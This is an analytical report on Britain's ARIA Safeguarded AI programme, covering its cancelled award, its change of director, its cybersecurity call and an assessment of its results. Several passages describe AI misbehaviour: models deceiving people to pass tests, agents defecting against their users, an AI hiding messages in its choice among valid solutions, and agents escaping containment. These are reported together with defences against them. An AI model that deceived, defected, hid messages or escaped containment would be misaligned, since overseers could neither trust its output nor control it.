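But the director's authority explains only part of this speed. Dalrymple already expected to reject everyone, but was going to finish the competition because he thought he had to. Rowstron made the crucial suggestion. Without him, ARIA would probably still have made no award, but it would have reached that decision in November or December, after reviews and interviews. His question therefore saved two or three months and a lot of pointless work, though probably not £18 million.

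The unfavourable reading is that Dalrymple was correcting his own mistake. He published ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* in February 2024, and about 19 months later ARIA abandoned a third of the programme's budgeted research because his expectations about AI had been wrong. Many other experts also underestimated AI progress, so this alone is not evidence of poor judgment. He had written in the thesis that the structure of the machine-learning area might change, but he did not say what would make him change it.

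The timing in 2025 is harder to excuse. METR published its research in March. ARIA opened the planning competition in April and the main one in June. Dalrymple said in November that new models had been surprising him for a year, so some of those surprises must have come before June. If he had reconsidered the award in the spring, ARIA could have saved up to £1 million in planning grants, and the applicants would not have spent their summer on applications.

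On balance, cancelling the award was the right decision, and ARIA could reasonably have made it about six months earlier. The plan was defensible when Dalrymple wrote it. The main fault was that nobody was required before each call to check whether the plan's central assumption still held.

A director who describes a change of plan as learning is more convincing if they name a claim that turned out to be false and point to evidence that others can check. Dalrymple did both for the machine-learning award, and the MirrorCode result later supported him. He also applied the lesson when choosing applications. Because he expected AI to change society sooner, he looked for applications in information technology, where teams find out quickly whether something works.

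Other signs look more like drift. The money stayed in Dalrymple's programme and went to the tools, which were closest to his mathematical interests. He said he had the same conviction in the programme's vision, although in 2024 he had argued that reaching safe and very powerful AI required success in all three areas. He also proposed the firewall without saying what result would count against the new plan. The change to the applications area is even harder to call learning, because ARIA had never set a test for the hypothesis it later said was false.

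A good way to distinguish the two is to ask what the director would have done if the evidence had gone the other way. If AI progress had been slow, Dalrymple would presumably have made the award, so the evidence did affect his decision. It is much less clear what evidence would have led him to put less money into tooling.

### A written stopping rule

A stopping rule is a commitment, made before the results arrive, to end a piece of work if the results fail to meet a set threshold. For the machine-learning award, the rule had to be based on how much specialised training would add, not just on how capable general-purpose models were. Suppose a general-purpose model solves 40 of 100 test problems and a specially trained version solves 70, so the training is clearly useful. If two years later they solve 90 and 93, the training adds very little. But if they solve 60 and 90, it adds as much as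 before, even though the general-purpose model has improved a lot.

ARIA could have adopted a rule like this one when it designed the award:

1. The applications teams write 400 test tasks, 100 for each of the four objectives, such as turning a pharmacy's delivery records into a formal model. ARIA keeps the tasks private so that AI companies cannot train on them.
2. Every six months, somebody outside the programme gives the tasks to the best general-purpose model and to a version that a small team has spent two months training for the work.
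3. ARIA cancels the award if the specially trained version leads by less than 10 percentage points in two tests running.
4. The director can overrule the result but has to publish the reasons within 30 days.
5. ARIA makes the decision at least eight weeks before any deadline for applicants.
6. If ARIA cancels the award, the money returns to its leadership team, and the director has to make a new case for it.

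The rule needs many tasks because small tests are noisy. If one version solves 60 out of 100 tasks and the other solves 70, and the results are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way. With 400 tasks, it falls to about 7 points. Requiring two tests in a row makes ARIA less likely to cancel the award because of one unlucky result.

Separate scores for the four objectives would also have let ARIA consider spending less than the full £18 million instead of nothing. If general-purpose AI had caught up in writing proofs but specialised training still helped a great deal with controllers, ARIA could have made a smaller award for controllers alone. It had made this difficult by deciding that one organisation should pursue all four objectives together.

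The rule could be wrong, because the tasks may not represent the real work or a two-month effort may understate what a serious team could do in two years. The director should therefore be able to overrule it, and the reasons should be public. Under the rule, Dalrymple would have had to explain in the spring of 2025 why he still wanted the award, early enough that the explanation could have spared people a summer's work.

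The tooling area now needs a similar rule, because it received the money and faces the same threat. Google DeepMind and DeepSeek trained AI to write formal proofs with existing software, while ARIA's platform is still unfinished. Ammann argues that engineers designed today's proof software for people, and that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel will need something different, especially for proofs far bigger than anyone has attempted. She may well be right. In her thesis she promised to keep reconsidering which goals count as ambitious as AI improves, but she set no threshold at which she would stop the work.

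ARIA could test her claim by giving the same agents the same 50 verification jobs, once with the best existing software and once with the new platform. If the platform had no clear advantage by mid-2027, the teams could stop adding features and use their last six months to move its most useful parts into software that people already use.

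## Replacing the director

Dalrymple stepped down as programme director four months after explaining the cancelled award. The programme had about 20 months left, and most of its tooling teams were already working from a plan that was largely his.

### The handover

According to the notes for his July interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple announced his departure on 1 April 2026 in an online thread about his new line of research, "Alignment with Awakening". An article ARIA published on 30 April described the handover as recent but did not give the exact date. Dalrymple had been director for about two and a half years, a little less than the usual term.

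ARIA briefly explained the change in an update on the page for Ammann's programme. It wrote that Dalrymple had "decided to transition" to technical adviser after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations. His new research was probably the main reason. He said in the interview that much of his work outside ARIA over the past year had been on system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how an AI model behaves. He had therefore probably started on the new subject before he left.

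ARIA said it chose Ammann partly because she had helped run the programme since before it began and knew the technical work and the funded teams. It said she had "effectively been running" the programme alongside Dalrymple. ARIA promised the tooling teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change, and told everyone that the core mission remained the same.

In the April article, by contrast, ARIA argued that most organisations would use a handover like this to stabilise, because they assume that continuity produces progress. ARIA said it does not share that assumption. It described its programmes as "designed to outlive their founders" and said that a new director brings new ideas and contacts. Both messages are reasonable, but one appointment cannot easily provide both continuity and a fresh start.

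Ammann is still the director in December 2026. Dalrymple remains on the team as technical adviser, and Agustín Martínez Suñé, who worked on formal verification and machine learning at Oxford, has Ammann's old job as science and technology lead.

### Why the programme changed opportunity space

Dalrymple's original space was built around a method. Its defining question, in ARIA's *‘Mathematics for Safe AI’ funding call*, was how to use mathematics, from scientific world models to proofs, to make powerful AI systems behave safely and as intended in the real world.

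In August 2026 ARIA merged its 14 opportunity spaces into seven, and Safeguarded AI moved into "Trust Everything, Everywhere". According to The Sociable, Fisher said the agency had noticed patterns across the old spaces and was combining them into long-term investments. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* describes trust as "the bottleneck to collective flourishing" and calls for the technology and institutions that would let people and machines thrive together.

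Ammann and Alex Obadia now share the space. ARIA's *Funding* lists her as director of Safeguarded AI and him as director of Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme on tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another. Each also has a portfolio of small grants. Some of Obadia's grants fund projects on hidden markers that prove where a manufactured part came from, a topic that would have fitted poorly under the title "Mathematics for Safe AI".

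Moving Safeguarded AI from a space defined by mathematics to one defined by trust makes administrative sense, and it may matter more when the programme ends. The next director could decide that formal proof was the wrong tool and still work on the space's central problem, whereas a space defined by mathematics would naturally lead to another programme about mathematics.

### What Dalrymple thinks now

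Dalrymple told his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that countries would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. He no longer thinks this is politically possible. He pointed to a Reuters report from late 2025 about China's huge effort to overcome its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. He argued that China's leaders have good reason to believe the effort will work, and that this belief removes their incentive to slow down, whether or not the effort succeeds.

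He also thinks that fear of AI has become too weak to sustain an agreement. He said coordination would be easy if everyone put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% or more, but the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. His own estimate has fallen too, and the show notes quote him as putting the chance of doom at less than 5%.

His 2024 model of the AI race gives the same result. If the chance of an accident with mainstream AI falls from 50% to 5% and the other numbers stay the same, breaking an agreement to use safe design is worth about 0.94 to a player, compared with 0.66 for keeping it. Both players would still do better by cooperating than by racing, which is worth 0.52 to each. His 5% also includes other routes to disaster, such as war and biological weapons, so the chance of an accident alone should be lower, which would make breaking the agreement even more attractive.

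Dalrymple is optimistic because he changed his mind about AI models. He has tested each new generation for wisdom, by which he means the ability to judge correctly what is good. He thinks there are facts about what is good, a position philosophers call moral realism. Until 2025 the models disappointed him, and he called OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar". Then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be heading in the right direction. He thinks later models have mostly continued the trend, though he considered Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps backwards.

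Dalrymple also has an explanation that does not depend on his own conversations. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code may start praising Hitler when asked about politicians. Dalrymple takes this as evidence that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training in one virtue should improve the others. Training a model only to pass tests can move it toward the evil end, because deception is sometimes the easiest way to pass. He thinks companies will limit this kind of training because customers don't want a product that lies to them. Labenz doubted that misalignment stops products from selling.

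Labenz also asked about a future in which AI agents do months of work at a time and each has a small chance of betraying its user. Dalrymple replied that if 20 AI systems work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on any day, a majority will never defect at once. If the defections are independent, he is right, since the chance of 11 or more on the same day is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

But this assumption failed in the example of the town with three gas generators. Suppose that on one day in 100,000, something in the shared input causes all 20 to defect together. With 10,000 such groups, that would happen somewhere about every ten days. Labenz raised the problem of correlated failures. Dalrymple thought that different prompts would probably be enough, and that using models from different companies would help further. The second suggestion seems much stronger, because copies of one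 model share any flaws from its training.

Dalrymple still expects rogue AI and thinks the transition will be bad for many people. When he proposed the Open Agency Architecture in 2022, he thought it would take five to ten years, while the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy thought it would take 30 to 60. Dalrymple now thinks even five to ten years is too slow for the architecture's original purpose, because the tools would need to be ready already.

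He still wants people to build the tools. He hopes that well-aligned AI systems will use them to prove things to each other, and so form a coalition strong enough to contain the rogue ones. He thinks cyberdefence is the most promising place to start, since software can in principle be fully defended. Proofs could also help against engineered diseases without anyone having to model a virus. For example, engineers could verify that a factory's robots can make only masks.

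Dalrymple also has a fuller answer to the worry that a powerful AI system could hide a message in its choice among acceptable solutions. People could add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape or the most even curvature, until only one solution qualified. The system would have to prove that its answer was the only one left. If each tie-breaker halved the options, ten of them would reduce 1,024 generator schedules to one, though most real tie-breakers would not divide the options so evenly.

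### When the author's reasons change

A programme can be worth continuing even if the original argument for it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a town starts building a sea wall because of a flood forecast that proves mistaken. The wall may still be worth finishing to protect the harbour, and the town should decide by comparing the cost of finishing it with the value of that protection.

By that standard, it is reassuring that Ammann does not rely on Dalrymple's new argument. She listed as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable, and whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Secure software would be valuable whatever the answer, because even if most AI turns out to be well aligned, people will still need protection from the rest.

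Dalrymple's evidence would also have been a poor basis for spending public money. He described the published research supporting his view as significant, but less so than "my non empirical vibes". In 2024 he had objected to judging AI systems by asking them questions and sampling the answers, but he now puts considerable weight on his own conversations with them. Nobody at ARIA could check his view, though he may well be right about the models and was candid about how he reached it.

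Dalrymple's premises have changed but his conclusion barely has, which should worry a funder. He wanted the tools when he expected governments to agree on gatekeepers, and he still wants them now that he expects a coalition of AI systems. The tools may be useful in very different futures, as compilers and databases are. Or he may have found a new reason for them because he has spent years on the idea. The best way to tell is to ask someone with no stake in the tools whether the new reason would have justified starting to build them.

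### The 2024 and 2026 theses compared

| | Dalrymple's thesis, 2024 | Ammann's thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields with quantitative safety guarantees | Make formal modelling and verification fast and broad enough to keep up with what AI produces |
| Theory of change | A successful demonstration persuades governments and developers to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Verified systems make society more resilient, and cheaper tools let other people build more of them |
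| Areas | Tooling, machine learning and applications | Tooling and applications |
| Users | Experts who write models with AI's help, and organisations such as grid operators | Fleets of AI agents, with small human teams that direct and audit them |
| Measure of success | A convincing demonstration in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds | Credible demonstrations on important systems by the end of 2027, and a toolkit that made them possible |

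Dalrymple's and Ammann's plans differ most in their theory of change. Under Dalrymple's plan, even a perfect demonstration would have failed in its main purpose if no government or company acted on it, whereas verified software protects whoever installs it, even if nobody else does. One of Ammann's three routes to impact is a more modest version of Dalrymple's hope, in which working examples gradually change what experts think is achievable.

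The new plan is therefore more robust, but it addresses less of the original problem. Dalrymple wanted a way to get useful work out of an AI system too dangerous to trust. More secure software would limit what such a system could break into, but it wouldn't stop a company from deploying one carelessly.

Because the users have changed, Ammann wants a database that stores a statement and checks its proof in a single operation. If an AI agent tried to record that a firewall never forwards messages from a blocked address, the database would accept the claim only with a valid proof. Other agents could then build on the claim without checking it again. Each agent would work on its own copy so that thousands could search for proofs at once. If two agents made incompatible changes, the software would report which requirement they had broken, whereas today's version-control systems report which lines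 of text clash.

Ammann wants the software to help people audit the specifications by showing them awkward cases and hidden assumptions, and by directing their attention to the decisions that matter. This is ambitious because a person has to understand enough to object, while the agents work far faster than anyone can read.

Much of the mathematics is unchanged. Ammann still wants a common language that can combine many kinds of model, still bets on category theory to provide it, and repeats the comparison with Codd's relational model. She could have changed little of this, because ARIA had already committed all the tooling money by May 2026 and only applications funding was left to allocate.

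### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened the £20 million cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. In it, Ammann argued that attackers have the advantage because defenders must secure every entrance, while an attacker needs only one. AI is increasing that advantage. Over two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious, and Claude Mythos Preview found one that had been in the security-focused OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. But if engineers can prove that a program never does anything outside its specification, attackers have no unintended behaviour to exploit.

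The call also includes evidence that AI is making such proofs practical. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote a program and proved it correct for 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. However, the benchmark supplied the specifications, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI can help people write good ones.

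Ammann estimated that solving the problem robustly worldwide would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The estimate covers only the 30–40% of cybercrime costs that don't depend on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers.

ARIA planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams", which build and verify software, and an independent "Red Team" that attacks it. A typical Blue Team would have two to four people and receive £2.5–3.5 million. It could budget about £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle, or nearly half its award over seven cycles.

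In each cycle, a Blue Team spends six weeks writing software and proofs, the Red Team attacks for a week, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. Ammann's team must approve the new target. Blue Teams own the software they write but have to publish every specification and proof. If they take no steps towards selling or deploying the software within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require them to release the code.

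Red Team attacks are a much tougher test than Dalrymple's plan had at the same stage, because attackers can exploit a bad specification even when the proof is correct. However, the Red Team may have too little time. It has one week for an attack, compared with six for the HACMS Red Team, though it can use AI and watch the Blue Teams work beforehand. ARIA also told Red Team applicants to expect three to five Blue Teams at once.

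ARIA then funded more projects than it had planned. In autumn 2026 it announced eight awards worth £22 million, an average of £2.75 million. With one Red Team, at least seven of the awards must have gone to Blue Teams. Unless ARIA expands the Red Team or staggers the attacks, each system will get less scrutiny than ARIA planned in its call.

ARIA's programme page highlights two of the targets. One is the containment of AI agents, which is close to Dalrymple's idea of treating unsafe AI "kind of like uranium" and putting it in an engineered vessel. A team would have to prove that an agent can't escape its container or affect anything without permission. The other is the code on millions of Android devices, where a single verified component could protect many people.

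Two worked examples in the call indicate the level of detail ARIA wanted, though they are illustrative and do not describe the awards. One is a control system for networks that use WireGuard, a program for making encrypted connections between computers. It decides which devices may connect and sends them the keys and addresses they need. The team would prove that only authorised devices can discover or reach a protected machine, even when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission.

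Suppose an engineer's laptop is stolen and the company revokes its access. The proof has to rule out every sequence of events in which the thief gets in with out-of-date settings, including sequences that no tester thought of. But the team could assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company identifies people correctly. A thief who persuades the help desk to approve a new laptop would therefore get onto the network even though the proof still holds.

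The other example is SSH, the standard way for administrators to log in to servers remotely. The attacker has no account but can send any data to the server. At a minimum, the team would verify the code that reads incoming messages, sets up the encrypted connection and checks the user's identity, including what happens when several events occur at once. A more ambitious team would add the code that runs several sessions over one connection, and eventually build a complete replacement server. Ammann cited regreSSHion, a flaw discovered in 2024, as an example of how one bug in this kind of program can give an attacker complete control of millions of machines.

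In both examples, unlike Dalrymple's power grids and epidemics, engineers wrote the system they have to model. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, asks whether AI-assisted proof is ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K fix. The awards should help answer that question, but they will show much less about whether anyone can build a trustworthy model of a drug supply chain.

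### An insider as successor

Choosing Ammann saved a lot of time. Dalrymple opened his first call about six months after he arrived, while Ammann opened hers within two months of his announcement. A newcomer would have had to learn unusual mathematics, meet the teams and write a thesis, and might then have had only a year left to use the thesis.

Ammann was also willing to change the programme. She accepted in print that agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, redesigned the tools around AI agents, and put verified software first, although ARIA had excluded it from the original applications call. But ARIA had announced the move to cybersecurity before the handover, and she took part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning award. These changes look more like a joint response to events by her and Dalrymple than a new director's fresh review of the plan.

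The central bet did not get the same examination. Ammann had coordinated *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and publicly defended the approach against critics. Dalrymple still advises her, and her new science lead comes from the same field. Fisher, who must approve the awards, became known for HACMS. All four are well qualified to spot a weak proof, but they also have good professional reasons to believe in formal methods. ARIA's announcements mention no rival candidate and no outside review of the new thesis.

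On balance, ARIA was right to appoint her. The tooling money was already committed, so even a hostile outsider could have redirected little beyond the applications budget, and the disruption might have outweighed the benefit of a new perspective. ARIA could still have asked a sceptic to review the tooling plan as if it were a new proposal. The best time would have been autumn 2025, before the £18 million moved into tooling, when a negative review could have changed where the money went.

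## Judging what the programme has produced

When ARIA first asked for applications teams, it wrote that the programme's success would depend on showing that its gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". By early December 2026, about two and a half years into the programme and with one year left, nobody had shown this. Safeguarded AI had produced a good deal of mathematics, some early software and a detailed study of drug supply chains.

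| Promise | What exists in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One long document that defines a common language for models, specifications and certificates | Papers on parts of the language; ARIA has not announced the document, which was due in September |
| A platform that stores models and checks proofs | Kolm, a proof database at an early stage of development |
| Software in which experts can build models | CatColab and Petrinaut, which let people draw models but are not yet a way to certify an AI system |
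| AI trained to write models, find proofs and control machinery | Nothing, because ARIA cancelled the award |
| Products or pilots with safety guarantees in two to four industries | Supply-chain models and some industrial pilots, with no published certificate; ARIA dropped the second phase |
| Verified security software, added in 2026 | Eight projects that have only just begun |

### The theory document and the software

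In his July interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that a document hundreds of pages long would appear in September, explaining how to combine many kinds of mathematical model, each with its own literature, into large models that work at several scales. ARIA has not announced it on its programme page and still describes it as the "intended output" in its list of funded projects. It may be late or circulating among the teams as a draft. A few months' delay would be normal for a document of this size, but Dalrymple expected programmers to turn the mathematics into code during 2027, the programme's last year, so any delay leaves less time for that work.

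He described Kolm as very early work that people were only starting to code. It is a database that checks proofs as people or AI agents build them, much as Ammann's thesis describes. Under the current plan, someone working in Lean could use Kolm for a step in a proof, and Kolm would accept proofs that Lean had already checked. That would let users keep their existing Lean proofs, but they would have to trust both checkers.

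Dalrymple also said the programme was on track to have useful tools at the end of 2027, but that on world modelling there was nothing yet that people could "go and play with". CatColab is already public, though, and the Topos Institute, a non-profit that develops software based on category theory, demonstrated it at a programme meeting in Bristol in August 2025. So he probably meant that no software could yet check a proof about a model of a grid or a factory.

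CatColab has also run into a mathematical difficulty. It treats each model as a category, meaning a collection of things and the relationships between them. Patterson (2026) wrote in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, a design proposal for the software, that many quantitative models don't usefully fit this pattern, such as systems of differential equations and stock-flow diagrams. Stock-flow diagrams track quantities such as the boxes of medicine in a warehouse and how fast they come and go. He proposed letting CatColab handle such models as plain sets. The developers did well to find the problem and look for a simple solution, but people use these kinds of model for grids and supply chains, so it is a little worrying that the developers were still settling this in February 2026.

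The most detailed practical work comes from the start-up HASH, which leads the programme's work on how people and AI systems use the tools together. Its Petrinaut software lets people draw and simulate Petri nets in a web browser. In a Petri net, tokens move between places according to rules. For example, a token for a batch of medicine might move from "quarantine" to "released" only when an inspector is free.

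### Joining two stability proofs

One of the programme's clearest theoretical results so far is about connecting systems that are each known to be stable. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, used a method in which engineers take each part separately, assume a limit on its inputs and prove a guaranteed limit on its outputs. They then check that every part's guarantee satisfies its neighbours' assumptions.

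A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system returns to its target after a disturbance. It assigns every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. This number keeps falling as long as nothing disturbs the system. Engineers can check this without working out how the system will move.

The following example is invented. Two regions of a power grid are connected. Let x be the first region's error, meaning how far its frequency is from the target, and let y be the second region's error. Each region corrects its own errors, but also disturbs its neighbour with strength c:

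rate of change of x = −x + cy

rate of change of y = −y + cx

1. **Certify the first region.** Use x² as its Lyapunov function. It changes at the rate 2x(−x + cy), which is −2x² + 2cxy. Since (x − cy)² can't be negative, 2cxy is at most x² + c²y². So x² changes at a rate of at most −x² + c²y². The first term is the region correcting itself, and the second is the most that its neighbour can add.
2. **Certify the second region.** In the same way, y² changes at a rate of at most −y² + c²x².
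3. **Connect them.** Add the two functions to get V = x² + y². V changes at a rate of at most −V + c²V.

Capucci and Myers call the quantity c²V the "slack". It is the part of the regions' self-correction that the connection uses up, and the combined system is certified only if some self-correction remains. If c is ½, the slack is V/4, so V still falls at a rate of at least 3V/4. If c is 2, the slack is 4V and the check fails. This result is correct because the connected grid is unstable, even though each region is stable alone. If both errors start at 1, for example, both will grow.

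The check can also reject a stable system. Suppose c is 2 but only the first region disturbs the second. Both errors shrink to zero, yet x² + y² still fails the check. The function 8x² + y² passes, because it changes at a rate of at most −4x² − y², which is always negative away from the target. Checking that 8 works is easy, but finding such a number could be hard in a large system.

The main benefit is that engineers can reuse their work. If a new controller in the first region meets the same assumption and guarantee, they have to redo only that controller's part of the proof. Under Capucci and Myers's general rule, the slack from each connection adds up, so engineers can keep adding parts until the total is too large. A second rule lets them certify a simple model and apply the certificate to a more detailed one, provided the simple model summarises the detailed one correctly. Dalrymple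 hopes that a very capable AI system will one day reason this way to prove things about whole supply chains and power grids.

### Whether the teams did good work

The Lyapunov result is solid but only partly new. Control engineers already knew how to connect stable systems in sequence. Capucci and Myers credit them for this and add a general framework that also covers systems that move in discrete steps or involve chance. They left practical software to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the framework makes real verification faster.

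It is too early to judge most of the other theory projects in this way, and very few people would be able to. ARIA made the job easier by having each team define success precisely at the start. By the end of 2027, ARIA could publish each of the 22 projects' original criteria next to what the team delivered, with comments from two mathematicians it does not fund. That would be better evidence than a count of papers, which tends to reward teams for splitting their results across several papers.

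HASH's supply-chain team did much of the preparatory work that ARIA wanted from the first applications phase. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people, built mathematical models and a library of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for certified AI. It is now working with industrial partners on products meant to cut costs and help deliver more drugs on time.

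Eighty interviews is a serious effort, and the team should at least have learned from them which problems companies would pay to solve. But the public account comes from ARIA and HASH, and neither has reported a saving or published a safety specification or certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, HASH's chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), wrote that the company was excited about extending its software to provide "probabilistic proofs of safety", which suggests that the software could not yet provide them. The best evidence by the end of 2027 would be a model that correctly predicts a partner's deliveries over a period whose records the team has not seen, and a planning tool that beats the partner's existing method on cost or shortages.

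### Whether the results fit together

Dalrymple needed one language from the theory teams, and they could all have done excellent work without producing it. When the mathematician John Baez wrote about the Bristol meeting, Capucci replied that a lot of the work in his area was "putting together already existing things", and that the innovation was mostly in doing it all at once.

The teams knew this from the start. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), which covers the theory projects, describes one team that planned either to embed other teams' mathematics in its own or to embed its own in theirs. Myers, at Topos Research UK, was responsible for integrating all the teams' work.

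That plan seems to have been too ambitious. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a blog post from Dalrymple's time as director, he kept only a few teams on the main project and let the rest work on whatever they wanted. The main project would have three parts, including a "categorical core", which was software for programming with ideas from category theory, and the "double operadic theory of systems", Myers's general account of how to connect systems. Most of the theory projects are still active, but some may no longer have anything to do with the common language.

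Narrowing the work was probably sensible. Asking one mathematician to reconcile 22 teams' ideas in about two years was unrealistic, and a small group's finished work would be more useful than an incomplete attempt to include everyone. But ARIA paid for a wide range of approaches partly to find out whether one language could express them all. If the final language covers only approaches that were already similar, ARIA still won't know, even if the document succeeds.

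The Lyapunov paper is evidence that the remaining parts do fit together. Capucci and Myers, who wrote it, had separate ARIA grants. They thanked Mirco Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead two other theory projects, and they plan to extend the method to supermartingale certificates, Giacobbe's subject. But Capucci and Myers already shared an approach, which made their work easier to combine than very different approaches would have been. The fit was still imperfect, because their general construction did not cover Lyapunov functions and they had to build that case separately, with a similar structure.

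A fair test of whether the results fit together, as the 2024 thesis required, would use a system with parts of several kinds, such as a refrigerated lorry that carries vaccines. The temperature changes continuously, the refrigerator breaks down at random, and a dispatcher follows a fixed set of rules. Three teams could each model and certify one part. Someone outside those teams would then connect the models in the programme's software and use it to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the vaccines spoil. The results would pass if the software could combine the three certificates into one without new mathematics from the theorists.

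### Whether anyone outside uses them

HASH has worked with companies in chemicals and biopharmaceuticals, and in May 2026 it was looking for partners in other industries. Neither HASH nor ARIA names the companies in these accounts or says how often they use the tools. The teams' use of each other's software is a good sign for the programme, but it isn't outside adoption, because ARIA pays for it.

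Early adoption is unlikely because the programme's useful tools are due just as its funding ends. Ammann writes that the most important applications will come from others after the programme ends. She is probably right, because new foundations take a long time to spread. The first commercial SQL database went on sale nine years after Codd's paper on the relational model. If hardly anybody uses ARIA's language at the end of 2027, that will be weak evidence against it. But her prediction can't be tested by then, so the programme should get little credit for it now.

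It would be encouraging if, by the end of 2027, three organisations without ARIA funding had used the tools in their ordinary work for six months. A HASH partner paying to continue after its pilot, or a regulator accepting a certificate as part of a safety case, would be even more encouraging. Downloads would show very little, because researchers download many tools they never use again.

The new cybersecurity projects may produce widely used software, but its users won't necessarily be using ARIA's tools. Ammann's definition of success requires both credible demonstrations and a toolkit "that makes those demonstrations possible". A security team that runs for seven eight-week cycles from autumn 2026 will finish around the end of 2027. If the toolkit becomes useful only then, the team will have done nearly all its proofs in something else, such as Lean. ARIA could end up with good verified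 software and an unfinished toolkit that contributed little to it, which would meet only the first half of Ammann's definition.

### Who should get the credit

ARIA should report the programme's results against both Dalrymple's original goal and Ammann's 2026 goals. Suppose that in December 2027 a verified login server is running on a million machines, but nobody has certified an AI controller for a grid or a supply chain. The programme will have missed Dalrymple's goal and met a large part of Ammann's. It would be unfair to judge Ammann only by the original plan, which she had good reasons to change. But if ARIA uses only the 2026 goals, a director can never fail as long as somebody rewrites the goals in time.

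Even a clear success would be hard to attribute to the programme, because AI has made proofs easier to produce everywhere. Suppose that proving a certain component correct took 50 days of skilled work in 2024 and takes 5 days in late 2027 with ARIA's platform. If the same job takes 7 days with Lean and the best AI available in 2027, the platform accounts for only 2 of the 45 days saved. To measure this, somebody would have to do the same jobs both ways at the same time.

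The comparison is harder for theory because ideas have several sources. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) published a general treatment of Lyapunov functions in category theory, *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, more than a year before Capucci and Myers's paper, and none of the three leads an ARIA theory project. They studied when a single system is stable, while Capucci and Myers studied how to connect several, so the papers don't duplicate each other, but they show that other people were pursuing similar ideas. Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate, who both lead theory projects, had co-written a paper on training neural networks to act as Lyapunov functions in 2021, about three years before the programme began.

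Myers's theory also has a long history. Baez (2025) explained in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that the theory drew some inspiration from his work on connecting systems, which his team uses to model epidemics. Similarly, Vilkinsons wrote that the software toolkit in Ammann's thesis closely resembles products his company, HASH, had been building for years.

The grant numbers on Capucci and Myers's paper show that ARIA paid for some of their time, though the two might have done some of this work without the money. The funding probably made a difference, because Capucci was working partly as an independent researcher and Baez reports that ARIA largely funds the British branch of Topos. Without the programme, fewer people in Britain would have been doing this work, and they would have had fewer reasons to talk to each other.

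Nobody knows what the researchers who joined the programme would have done otherwise. Baez, who decided not to join, pointed out that category theorists have other choices, including software for epidemic modelling and ways to measure biodiversity. If ARIA drew people away from work like that, the loss of that work should be counted in addition to the £59 million the programme costs. Baez was struck by how many British category theorists had joined, so it would be hard to find enough of them outside the programme to measure its effect by comparing the two groups.

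### Outside assessments

Nobody outside ARIA appears to have published an assessment of what Safeguarded AI has achieved. ARIA's annual reports include a certificate from the Comptroller and Auditor General, but it covers the agency's accounts, not the quality of the work by the 22 theory teams that ARIA funded. The National Audit Office does not seem to have examined whether the programme was good value.

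Parliament has examined related problems but not the programme itself. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises ARIA's sponsoring department and its public bodies, published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety and security. The report has sections on the independent verification of safety claims and on "enforceable containment", two problems that Dalrymple wanted gatekeepers to solve, but no chapter on ARIA. It is mainly about how to regulate AI companies, so the omission is not a judgment on the programme.

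Baez is probably the best-informed outsider to comment publicly, though he is not entirely detached, because some of his former students work on the programme. He was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety rather than on making AI more powerful, but he thought the project could also have bad effects. In August 2025 he wrote that he had "no idea how successful it will be".

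## How much rests on one judgment, and ways to spread the risk

Safeguarded AI's £59 million is about 7% of the roughly £800 million that ARIA started with, and ARIA now has 15 programmes. If this one fails completely, the agency can absorb the loss. The stake looks bigger for AI safety research in Britain, which has few funders.

### Public money for AI safety in Britain

The largest of these funders is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation with more than 100 technical staff. AISI tests advanced AI models for risks to national security and public safety. It also researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend (alignment) and how to limit the damage if they don't.

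In October 2025 DSIT planned to give AISI £60 million a year until 2030 to maintain its current operations. A year later the Chancellor announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends the extra money over the four years to 2030, it will have £90 million a year, about six times Safeguarded AI's average.

AISI also funds outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund offered grants of up to £200,000, according to Grants Online's *New £5 Million Fund for Research on AI Security (UK / Worldwide)*. AISI launched a larger scheme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with other funders, including ARIA. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million by February 2026.

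| | Money | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £240m over four years, plus the £120m announced in October 2026 | Testing AI models; research on safeguards, alignment and control |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m, 2024 to 2027 | Formal models, proofs and the tools for them |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | £49.8m | Secure dealings between AI agents |
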